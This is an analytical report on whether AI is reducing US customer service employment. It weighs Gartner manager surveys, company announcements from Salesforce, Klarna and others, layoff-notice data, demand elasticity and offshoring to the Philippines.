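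If all the departments were the same size, that would come to 3.5 percent of all agents (0.21 × 16.7), or about 2.3 percent a year. US customer service employment fell 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025. The comparison is rough because the periods only partly overlap, large departments may have cut more than small ones, and Gartner's earlier surveys covered managers worldwide. Still, the reductions managers attribute to AI seem large enough to matter, at perhaps half the rate of the US decline.

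In the same survey, 45 percent of managers reported a hiring freeze, 39 percent were moving agents to other parts of the business, and 20 percent were using forced reductions. Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, describes most of these methods as indirect and slow to show results. A manager who froze hiring in June 2026 could truthfully have told Gartner in July that AI had not yet reduced headcount, but with 60 percent of agents leaving each year, the centre would be a quarter smaller by Christmas. The 21 percent figure could therefore understate the reductions managers have already set in motion. It could also be too high if some managers blamed AI for a freeze that head office had imposed to save money.

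An earlier Gartner survey covered 321 managers in the autumn of 2025. In December, Gartner (2025) reported that 20 percent had reduced agent staffing because of AI, while 55 percent had kept staffing stable and handled more customers. In April, Gartner (2026) reported from what appears to be the same survey that 31 percent "have implemented, or are planning" layoffs in response to AI through the first quarter of 2027. The 31 percent figure includes planned layoffs, which may explain why it seems to contradict the 20 percent figure.

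The 31 percent figure includes both managers who had already laid people off and managers who only intended to, over a period that ran more than a year past the interview. It also covers only layoffs, though a department can reduce staffing without them. The 20 and 21 percent figures measure the same thing and hardly differ, so the published sequence (20, 31, then 21 percent) is not evidence that AI cuts surged and then reversed. With samples of this size, a change of several points could be due to chance.

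According to the April release, 63 percent of managers are also reducing frontline headcount gradually through attrition. This is hard to reconcile with the 55 percent who reported stable staffing, unless some of the 63 percent had only begun or were describing plans. Or many managers who let their teams shrink may not think of AI as the cause. In either case, attrition is much more common than layoffs in these departments.

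Gartner's analysts generally think that AI has played a smaller part than the headlines imply. Kathy Ross said in February that broader economic conditions had influenced most recent reductions, according to Gartner (2026), which gives no figures for how much. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4 percent of the organizations in the 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI. A department that cuts staff because it expects AI to save money has still made an AI-attributed cut, even if the savings never arrive.

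### Rehiring

If companies cut staff hoping AI would do the work, some should have had to hire again. In the 2026 survey, 7 percent of managers said their organizations had rehired after earlier reductions, and 11 percent planned to within 18 months. That 7 percent equals a third of the 21 percent who had cut agents because of AI. But some of those who rehired had probably cut staff for other reasons, so the share of AI-related cuts followed by rehiring is likely to be lower than a third.

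Gartner has forecast much more rehiring. In February it predicted that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that employers would rehire 30 percent of the workers they had replaced with AI by 2029, often at a higher cost. Both forecasts are analysts' judgements, and rehiring so far is well below the level predicted in the first. BLS would still count rehired workers in customer service under their new titles, because it classifies jobs by the work done. A large wave of rehiring would therefore raise customer service employment, but neither of the government's surveys had recorded a recovery by 2025.

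### Company cases

Salesforce is the most cited example. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in late summer 2025 that the company had gone from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. That 44 percent cut is far above the average in Gartner's survey. Salesforce then said that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into other work such as sales. So some of the 4,000 still worked for Salesforce, and others had left without being dismissed.

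Salesforce also sells that software, so Benioff's figure advertised it as well as explaining the cuts. Its support engineers solve technical problems for people who use its software, so BLS would probably count those in the United States as help-desk workers, whose numbers were still growing in May 2025.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said this was the work of 700 full-time agents. An agent in the example centre spends 1,360 hours a year on contacts, or about 113 hours a month. At that rate, 700 agents would have about 2 minutes for each conversation, whereas Klarna said a typical request had previously taken 11 minutes. Either the human agents had handled several chats at once, or the assistant took mostly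 the quickest requests. In the second case, the 700 agents are a more realistic measure of the labour saved than the two-thirds of chats.

In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This was only a partial reversal, as Klarna kept its AI assistant and later said that it was doing the work of more agents than before. In its filing for a stock market listing, Klarna reported that its workforce had fallen from 5,527 to 3,422 in the two years to December 2024, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Most of the customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so the fall in Klarna's own headcount is weak evidence about their jobs.

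In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking people to work overtime. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs had not been redundant, and offered to let the workers stay. This is one of the few cases in which someone with inside knowledge had a reason to check the employer's explanation.

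In July 2026 Uber cut 10 percent of its customer service team. A hiring freeze of about two months would shrink a team by that much at typical contact-centre turnover, so other companies could make cuts of this size without announcing them.

Atlassian, an Australian company that makes software for programmers and IT departments, cut 150 customer support jobs in July 2025. It said that improvements to its products and tools had reduced customers' need for help. This could mean that an AI tool was answering their questions, or that the software had fewer faults. An employer can give such an explanation without hiding anything, but its cut would probably not appear in any count of AI-attributed cuts.

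### Reasons to overstate the role of AI

Managers who blame layoffs on AI make their company seem modern and efficient, and they avoid telling investors that sales are weak or that they hired too many people in 2021. Peter Cappelli, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that companies have exploited investors' reactions before. Share prices used to rise when a company announced layoffs, so some companies announced layoffs that they did not carry out. The effect faded once investors noticed. He advises reading announcements that credit AI closely, because many say only that the company expects AI to cover the work in future, which he describes as "just hoping".

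A report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, also described in Fortune, used Challenger's 2025 figures to argue that the public overestimated layoffs caused by AI. In a survey of about 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a careers website, roughly six in ten said that they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble. Surveys by such websites are poor evidence of exact proportions, and the managers may have been responding to both AI and financial trouble.

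Companies that sell AI, such as Salesforce, have a further motive for attributing job cuts to it, because doing so can promote their products. Technology companies account for 26 percent of all announced cuts in 2026, more than any other industry. In November, the explanation spread to consumer goods companies and insurers, which have no AI products to promote but still have shareholders to satisfy.

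### Reasons to understate it

Employers who say that a bot has replaced workers can anger the remaining staff, unions and the public, and may also put off customers. In a Gartner survey of 5,801 US customers in early 2025, 54 percent trusted human agents more than AI for product recommendations, and 32 percent trusted AI more. A bank that wants customers to believe they can always reach a person has little to gain from publicising how few service staff it employs.

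Executives sometimes give different audiences different reasons for job cuts. In October 2025 Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in a memo that described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Within days its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to the company's culture.

Employers seem to avoid unpopular reasons when they can choose what to say. In Challenger's 2025 count, they attributed 20 of 1.2 million cuts to moving work to another country. If the count understates offshoring that much, it could also greatly understate cuts due to AI. But the comparison is imperfect, because AI has some appeal to offset the bad publicity and offshoring has none.

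Verizon's job cuts in November 2025 show that outsiders can infer little about AI's role when an employer doesn't cite it. Telephone companies announced 15,139 cuts that month, most of them at Verizon, while all US employers together attributed only 6,280 to AI. Most of Verizon's cuts must therefore have been attributed to something else, such as restructuring, the most cited reason that month. A company could cite restructuring whether it was replacing staff with bots, losing customers or removing excess managers.

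### Layoff notices and confidential surveys

A company's explanation for layoffs is more informative when it isn't addressed to investors. US law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs. New York State has stricter rules, and in March 2025 it became the first state to ask on its notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the layoff. An employer that answers yes has to name the technology, such as AI or robots.

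Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has included a box for companies to tick if automation contributed to the cuts. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since then had ticked it, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had both talked publicly about AI making their workforces more efficient. This supports the view that companies overstate AI in public, because a false statement to a state agency carries more risk than an optimistic memo. But a company that expects AI to do the work next year can honestly leave the box empty, and another might leave it empty to avoid attention. The form also misses departments that shrink through attrition, because companies don't have to file a notice when they leave vacancies unfilled.

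Central banks survey firms in confidence, so firms have little reason to impress anyone or hide anything. In an August 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, about 1 percent of service firms in and around New York said they had laid off workers because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10 percent a year earlier. However, 13 percent expected to do so in the next six months. Similarly, most executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey saw no effect of AI on headcount.

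These answers are hard to compare with Challenger's 21 percent, because they are shares of firms and Challenger's figure is a share of announced cuts. Both could be right if one firm in a hundred laid people off because of AI and that firm was the size of Amazon. Neither survey separates customer service from the rest of the company. Gartner's does, and 21 percent of the employers it surveyed said that AI had already reduced their staff, the highest share in any of these surveys. That would be expected if AI has affected customer service more than other work.

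In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require large employers to report their AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter, along with the number of positions they decided not to fill because of AI. For customer service, the number of unfilled positions would be more useful than any count of layoffs, provided that managers can say which vacancies they would have filled without AI.

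## Whether offshoring and growing demand account for the change in headcount

The number of customer service representatives in the United States can change for reasons largely unrelated to how well AI tools work, such as customers contacting companies more or less often or companies moving the work abroad. Growing demand can hide job losses caused by AI. Offshoring also lowers the US headcount, so its effect can be mistaken for that of AI.

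### How demand can offset a productivity gain

When an AI assistant shortens each contact, a company needs less labour per contact but may handle more contacts because each one costs less. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity demanded when the price falls by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price cut brings 0.5 percent more contacts.

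The number of agents a centre needs is proportional to the number of contacts times the handling time. If the company passes on the whole saving, the price falls in proportion to handling time, and contacts rise in proportion to handling time raised to the power of minus the elasticity. Multiplying the two gives:

agents needed ∝ handling time^(1 − elasticity)

The example centre has 122 agents and a million contacts a year. If an assistant cuts its handling time by 15 percent, the outcome depends on the elasticity:

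| Elasticity of demand | Contacts a year | Agents needed | Change in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 104 | −15% |
| 0.5 | 1,085,000 | 113 | −8% |
| 1 | 1,176,000 | 122 | none |
| 1.5 | 1,276,000 | 133 | +8% |

The same tool can therefore remove jobs or add them. At an elasticity of 0.5, giving it to every US representative would have cut employment by about 8 percent, less than the actual fall of 10 percent. Assistants of this kind could explain the whole decline only if cheaper service attracted hardly any extra contacts.

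The formula favours the optimistic view because it assumes that the price falls as much as handling time. The price may fall less, since wages are only part of the cost of a call and companies may keep some of the saving. If a 15 percent time saving lowers the price by only 9 percent, the elasticity of demand must be about 1.7 to keep employment from falling.

The argument that growing demand offsets job losses fits AI tools that assist agents better than bots that work alone. Suppose a support centre's bot answers instantly at any hour, and customers respond with 200,000 extra easy questions a year, a 20 percent increase in contacts. If the bot resolves nine-tenths of the extra questions and agents spend 11.5 minutes on each of the rest, the centre needs only 3 more agents.

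The economist James Bessen based the argument about demand on the history of the textile, steel and car industries. Machines reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth or ton of steel, yet employment grew for decades because lower prices brought in so many new buyers. Employment fell once most people had as much cloth as they wanted and further price cuts did little to raise sales. Whether AI adds customer service jobs therefore depends on how much help customers want but do not yet get.

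Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, thinks there is a lot of unmet demand. According to Fortune (2026), he calls his theory the "Jevons employment effect", after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise coal consumption. In the formula, Slok is claiming that the elasticity is above 1.

### What "price" means when the call is free

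Most customers pay nothing to call a support line, so what deters them is the time and trouble it takes. Someone who finds a $6 mistake on a phone bill may not wait 40 minutes to correct it but might wait two minutes. If a centre buys an AI assistant and keeps all its staff, waiting times fall and some of these people start to call.

The company's own cost of answering affects how much help it offers, including whether it prints a phone number on the bill, opens the chat line at weekends, or answers in Spanish. Slok's argument is mainly about these decisions. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that lower costs mean "more customers served, more channels opened and more markets worth reaching".

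Cheaper service probably increases some kinds of contact more than others. The number of calls about missing parcels depends on how much people order, not on what a call costs the shop. Returns, repairs and similar requests made up more than half of the chats on Taobao, and cheaper service would bring few additional ones. It would bring many more conversations about sales and advice, because shops could afford to talk to every undecided visitor.

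Direct evidence is scarce because BLS counts representatives but not the calls they answer. The closest evidence comes from managers and outsourcing companies. Most managers in Gartner's autumn 2025 survey had kept staffing stable while handling more customers, which suggests that growing demand absorbed the staff time saved at many companies. Concentrix, an American company that runs contact centres for other businesses, reports that automation of simple requests reduces the number of phone contacts, but that the remaining calls and chats are getting longer. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to US regulators, for the year to November 2025 gives no figures for either trend, so the net effect on its need for agents is unclear.

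Its French competitor Teleperformance is a more useful comparison because it reports results by type of work. According to Teleperformance's *2026 first half results* (2026), revenue from customer care grew by a low single-digit percentage. Revenue from "Trust & Safety", which includes checking what people post on online platforms, fell sharply. In the Americas, the company blames the fall on tougher competition and on automation, which reduced the volume of work. Demand for Teleperformance's human customer care therefore held up while automation shrank another of its services. This does not prove that total demand for customer care rose, because Teleperformance may have won some of the work from competitors or from clients' own call centres.

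Growing demand is also a plausible reason US employers added help-desk jobs. Companies keep buying more software and equipment, and their employees need help with it. The AI tools may also have saved little labour by May 2025.

### Slok's argument from the Philippines

The Philippines overtook India as the largest employer of call-centre workers about 15 years ago, according to Rogelberg. *Industry Overview* (2026), from the industry's trade association, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), reports that employment rose every year, from 1.15 million in 2016 to 1.57 million in 2022 and 1.89 million in 2025. Of the 2025 total, 1.68 million worked in contact centres and business services such as accounting, human resources and content checking. The rest mostly worked in information technology. North American clients account for 65 to 70 percent of the industry's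 business.

Slok (2026) argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, job losses should appear first in the Philippines and India, where outsourcing accounts for a large share of employment. But unemployment has fallen since 2021 in both countries, to about 5 percent in the Philippines and 6 percent in India. He also points to growth in Philippine call-centre jobs, which Rogelberg reports as "nearly doubling to 2 million" between 2016 and 2025.

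That growth figure is too high. The association's series shows a rise of 64 percent across the whole outsourcing industry, including software developers and animators. But Philippine outsourcing still had not collapsed by 2025.

The unemployment rate is much weaker evidence. The Philippine labour force is about 50 million, so the outsourcing industry employs roughly 4 percent of it. If AI had eliminated a tenth of the industry's jobs and none of those workers had found other work, the national rate would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points. In India the industry's share is even smaller. The comparison also starts in 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping unemployment high, so the rate would probably have fallen since then regardless of AI's effect on call centres.

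As in the United States, the rate also misses people whom companies never hired. Diane Gherson, a former head of human resources at IBM, suggests in The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* that companies are quietly hiring fewer people for low-paid, high-turnover jobs. Call-centre jobs fit that description in both Manila and Ohio.

Growth in the industry's employment doesn't rule out displacement either. The economist J.C. Punongbayan notes in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that companies can remove some positions while adding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. Employment grew by about 8 percent in 2023, 7 percent in 2024 and 4 percent in 2025. Growth of 7 or 8 percent in 2025 would have added around 65,000 more jobs than the industry did. However, employment also grew by an average of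 about 4 percent a year from 2016 to 2019, so the slowdown may only be the end of the pandemic boom.

### Did the US jobs move to the Philippines?

Slok interprets the growth in Philippine call-centre employment as a sign that companies are buying more customer service, but part of that growth could be work moved from the United States. Moving call centres to Manila would add jobs there even if demand for customer service did not increase.

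Offshoring to the Philippines could account for much of the fall in US customer service jobs. Between 2022 and 2025 the Philippine outsourcing industry added 320,000 jobs, while the United States lost 284,090 customer service jobs. If North American clients' share of the new jobs matches their share of the industry's business, about 210,000 to 220,000 of those jobs serve North American clients, equal to roughly three-quarters of the US loss.

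Earlier years make this explanation less convincing. The US column below uses BLS's May counts.

| Year | Philippine outsourcing industry | US customer service representatives | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.15 million | 2.71 million | 3.86 million |
| 2019 | 1.30 million | 2.92 million | 4.22 million |
| 2022 | 1.57 million | 2.88 million | 4.45 million |
| 2025 | 1.89 million | 2.60 million | 4.49 million |

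The Philippines added 270,000 jobs from 2019 to 2022, nearly as many as in the next three years, but the United States lost only about 39,000. So Philippine growth on this scale doesn't necessarily mean large US losses. However, the US hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 may have hidden some relocation.

The combined total is a better test, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change it. It grew by 9 percent from 2016 to 2019, by 5 percent from 2019 to 2022 and by less than 1 percent from 2022 to 2025. If it had grown by 5 percent again, there would have been about 200,000 more jobs in 2025. Relocation to the Philippines can't explain that shortfall, but automation, weak demand and relocation to countries outside the table could. Teleperformance, for example, describes Egypt as a fast-growing offshore location.

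The slowdown also weakens Slok's argument. If AI were making customer service so cheap that companies bought much more of it, the combined workforce should have grown faster after 2022. But the combined total is a rough measure, because the Philippine figure includes accountants, programmers and people who serve Australian or European customers.

Offshoring also doesn't fully explain the cuts, because companies can move help-desk work abroad too, yet US employers added help-desk jobs while customer service shrank. IBPAP lists IT service desks among the established services of the centres that multinational companies run for themselves in the Philippines. On-site tasks protect part of the occupation, but offshoring didn't reduce every kind of job that companies can move.

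### Hiring and revenue in 2026

The Philippine outsourcing industry was still growing in 2026, though more slowly. IBPAP forecasts 1.94 million workers for the year, up 2.6 percent, the smallest increase since 2020. Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026) reports that the contact-centre association expects its part of the industry to grow from 1.68 million to 1.73 million workers. Executives surveyed by the association ranked AI third among the drivers of growth, after more work from existing clients and the arrival of new ones. The association's members sell these services, so they have reason to sound optimistic about AI.

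The outlook for 2028 is much less certain. In July, IBPAP (2026) projected between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers by that year, down from an earlier target of 2.5 million. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) reports that the industry cited the rapid adoption of AI and stronger foreign competition. The low projection is about 5 percent below the forecast for 2026, so the association now considers a decline possible. Punongbayan is less alarmed by the lower target. The old target would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year from 2025, while the top of the new range requires about 4 percent, close to the growth in 2025.

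Official totals may be slow to show a downturn. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes "floating status", under which Philippine employers can suspend workers for up to six months without formally dismissing them. The American outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers, and former employees say it was because Verizon had ended its contract. If so, Verizon was cutting customer service abroad around the time it was cutting jobs at home, which doesn't look like relocation to the Philippines. Verizon could still have given the work to another contractor.

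Other companies were expanding. Ammachchi reports that Concentrix announced a site in Quezon City, where it expects to create 4,000 jobs, and that more than a dozen foreign outsourcing companies grew in the Philippines over twelve months.

There is less evidence on India. Teleperformance reported strong results there in the first half of 2026 because of steady demand for offshore services. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (June 2026) reported that automation was starting to take over tasks from outsourced workers in both countries. The two reports are compatible, but neither measures hiring.

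Revenue at the large outsourcing companies weakened during 2026. Concentrix (2026) reported that its revenue rose 1.9 percent in the quarter to May, and StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) reported that it fell 1.2 percent in the next quarter. Teleperformance had forecast revenue growth of 0 to 2 percent for the year, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, but by November it expected a fall, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026).

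An outsourcing company's revenue can fall without job cuts when it moves work to countries where it charges less. Suppose a bank pays a contractor $30 an hour for each of 100 agents in Texas, then has the contractor move the work to Manila for $12 an hour per agent. The contractor's revenue from the bank falls 60 percent, but it still employs 100 agents. Teleperformance named faster offshoring and the decline in Trust & Safety as the two main reasons for its lower revenue in the first half of 2026.

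US politics may also be slowing offshoring. Punongbayan mentions a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and proposals by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, to bring call-centre work back. American clients might postpone expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect. If they do, a slowdown there in 2026 could be wrongly attributed to AI.

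### AI that makes offshoring easier

Lower wages give American companies a reason to move calls abroad. Rogelberg reports that Filipino call-centre workers earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States. Companies that kept their calls at home despite this gap often worried that customers would struggle to understand foreign agents or object to them.

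AI can make offshore agents easier for customers to understand. Concentrix sells software that makes an agent's pronunciation clearer during a call and removes background noise, as well as a program that translates text in more than 90 languages. An agent in Manila who uses such tools may satisfy an American customer who would previously have asked for someone else.

Evidence from trade in goods suggests that the effect could be substantial. Rogelberg describes research by Brynjolfsson in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington told Rogelberg that something similar may now be happening with labour, as language becomes less of a barrier to buying it from abroad. But a phone agent has to understand an upset customer immediately, whereas a buyer can take time over a translated listing, so the eBay result is weak evidence of how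 many calls would move abroad.

If an insurer closes a call centre in Ohio and opens one in Manila because of accent software, AI has caused the US job losses even though no bot answers calls. A comparison of occupations by AI exposure would count those losses as an effect of AI, but a study of how many calls bots handle in place of staff would not detect them. The employer's announcement probably wouldn't reveal the cause either, since companies hardly ever cite offshoring when they announce job cuts.

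The same tools can also create Philippine jobs unrelated to American losses, for example when a Japanese shop hires Filipino agents to answer translated chats. But bots may eventually reduce the number of jobs sent abroad. Simple requests are the easiest to offshore because an agent can follow a script, and they are also the easiest for software to answer.

### Data that would separate the causes

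Each cause on its own would leave a different pattern in company records, if nothing else changed:

| Cause | Contacts from customers | Contacts reaching a human | US agents | Agents abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work moves abroad | Same | Same | Fewer | More |
| Bots answer customers | Same or more | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Assistants speed up agents | Same or more | Same or more | Usually fewer | Usually fewer |
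| Weak customer demand | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |

Job losses in the US alongside gains in the Philippines match only the first row, but several causes can operate at once. Suppose a bank's US agents answered 100,000 contacts a month in 2022 and 60,000 in 2025. If its Manila agents took on 30,000 of the missing 40,000 contacts and a bot resolved the other 10,000, three-quarters of the lost US work was offshored and a quarter was automated. An economist who had only the headcounts would see only that the bank had fewer agents in the US and more in the Philippines.

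Researchers would need monthly records from the same companies that show how many contacts software, US agents and foreign agents each resolved, and how long they took. Outsourcing companies probably have much of this data, because clients pay them by the hour, by the contact or by the result. The records would also have to cover in-house call centres, since a company that closes its own centre and hires a contractor abroad appears in the contractor's records only as a new client.

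To measure offshoring that AI made possible, researchers would also need to know when each foreign site received accent or translation software. They could then compare sites that got it early with sites that got it later, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with the assistant at the software company. If American clients moved more calls to the early sites only in the months after installation, the software would be the likely reason.
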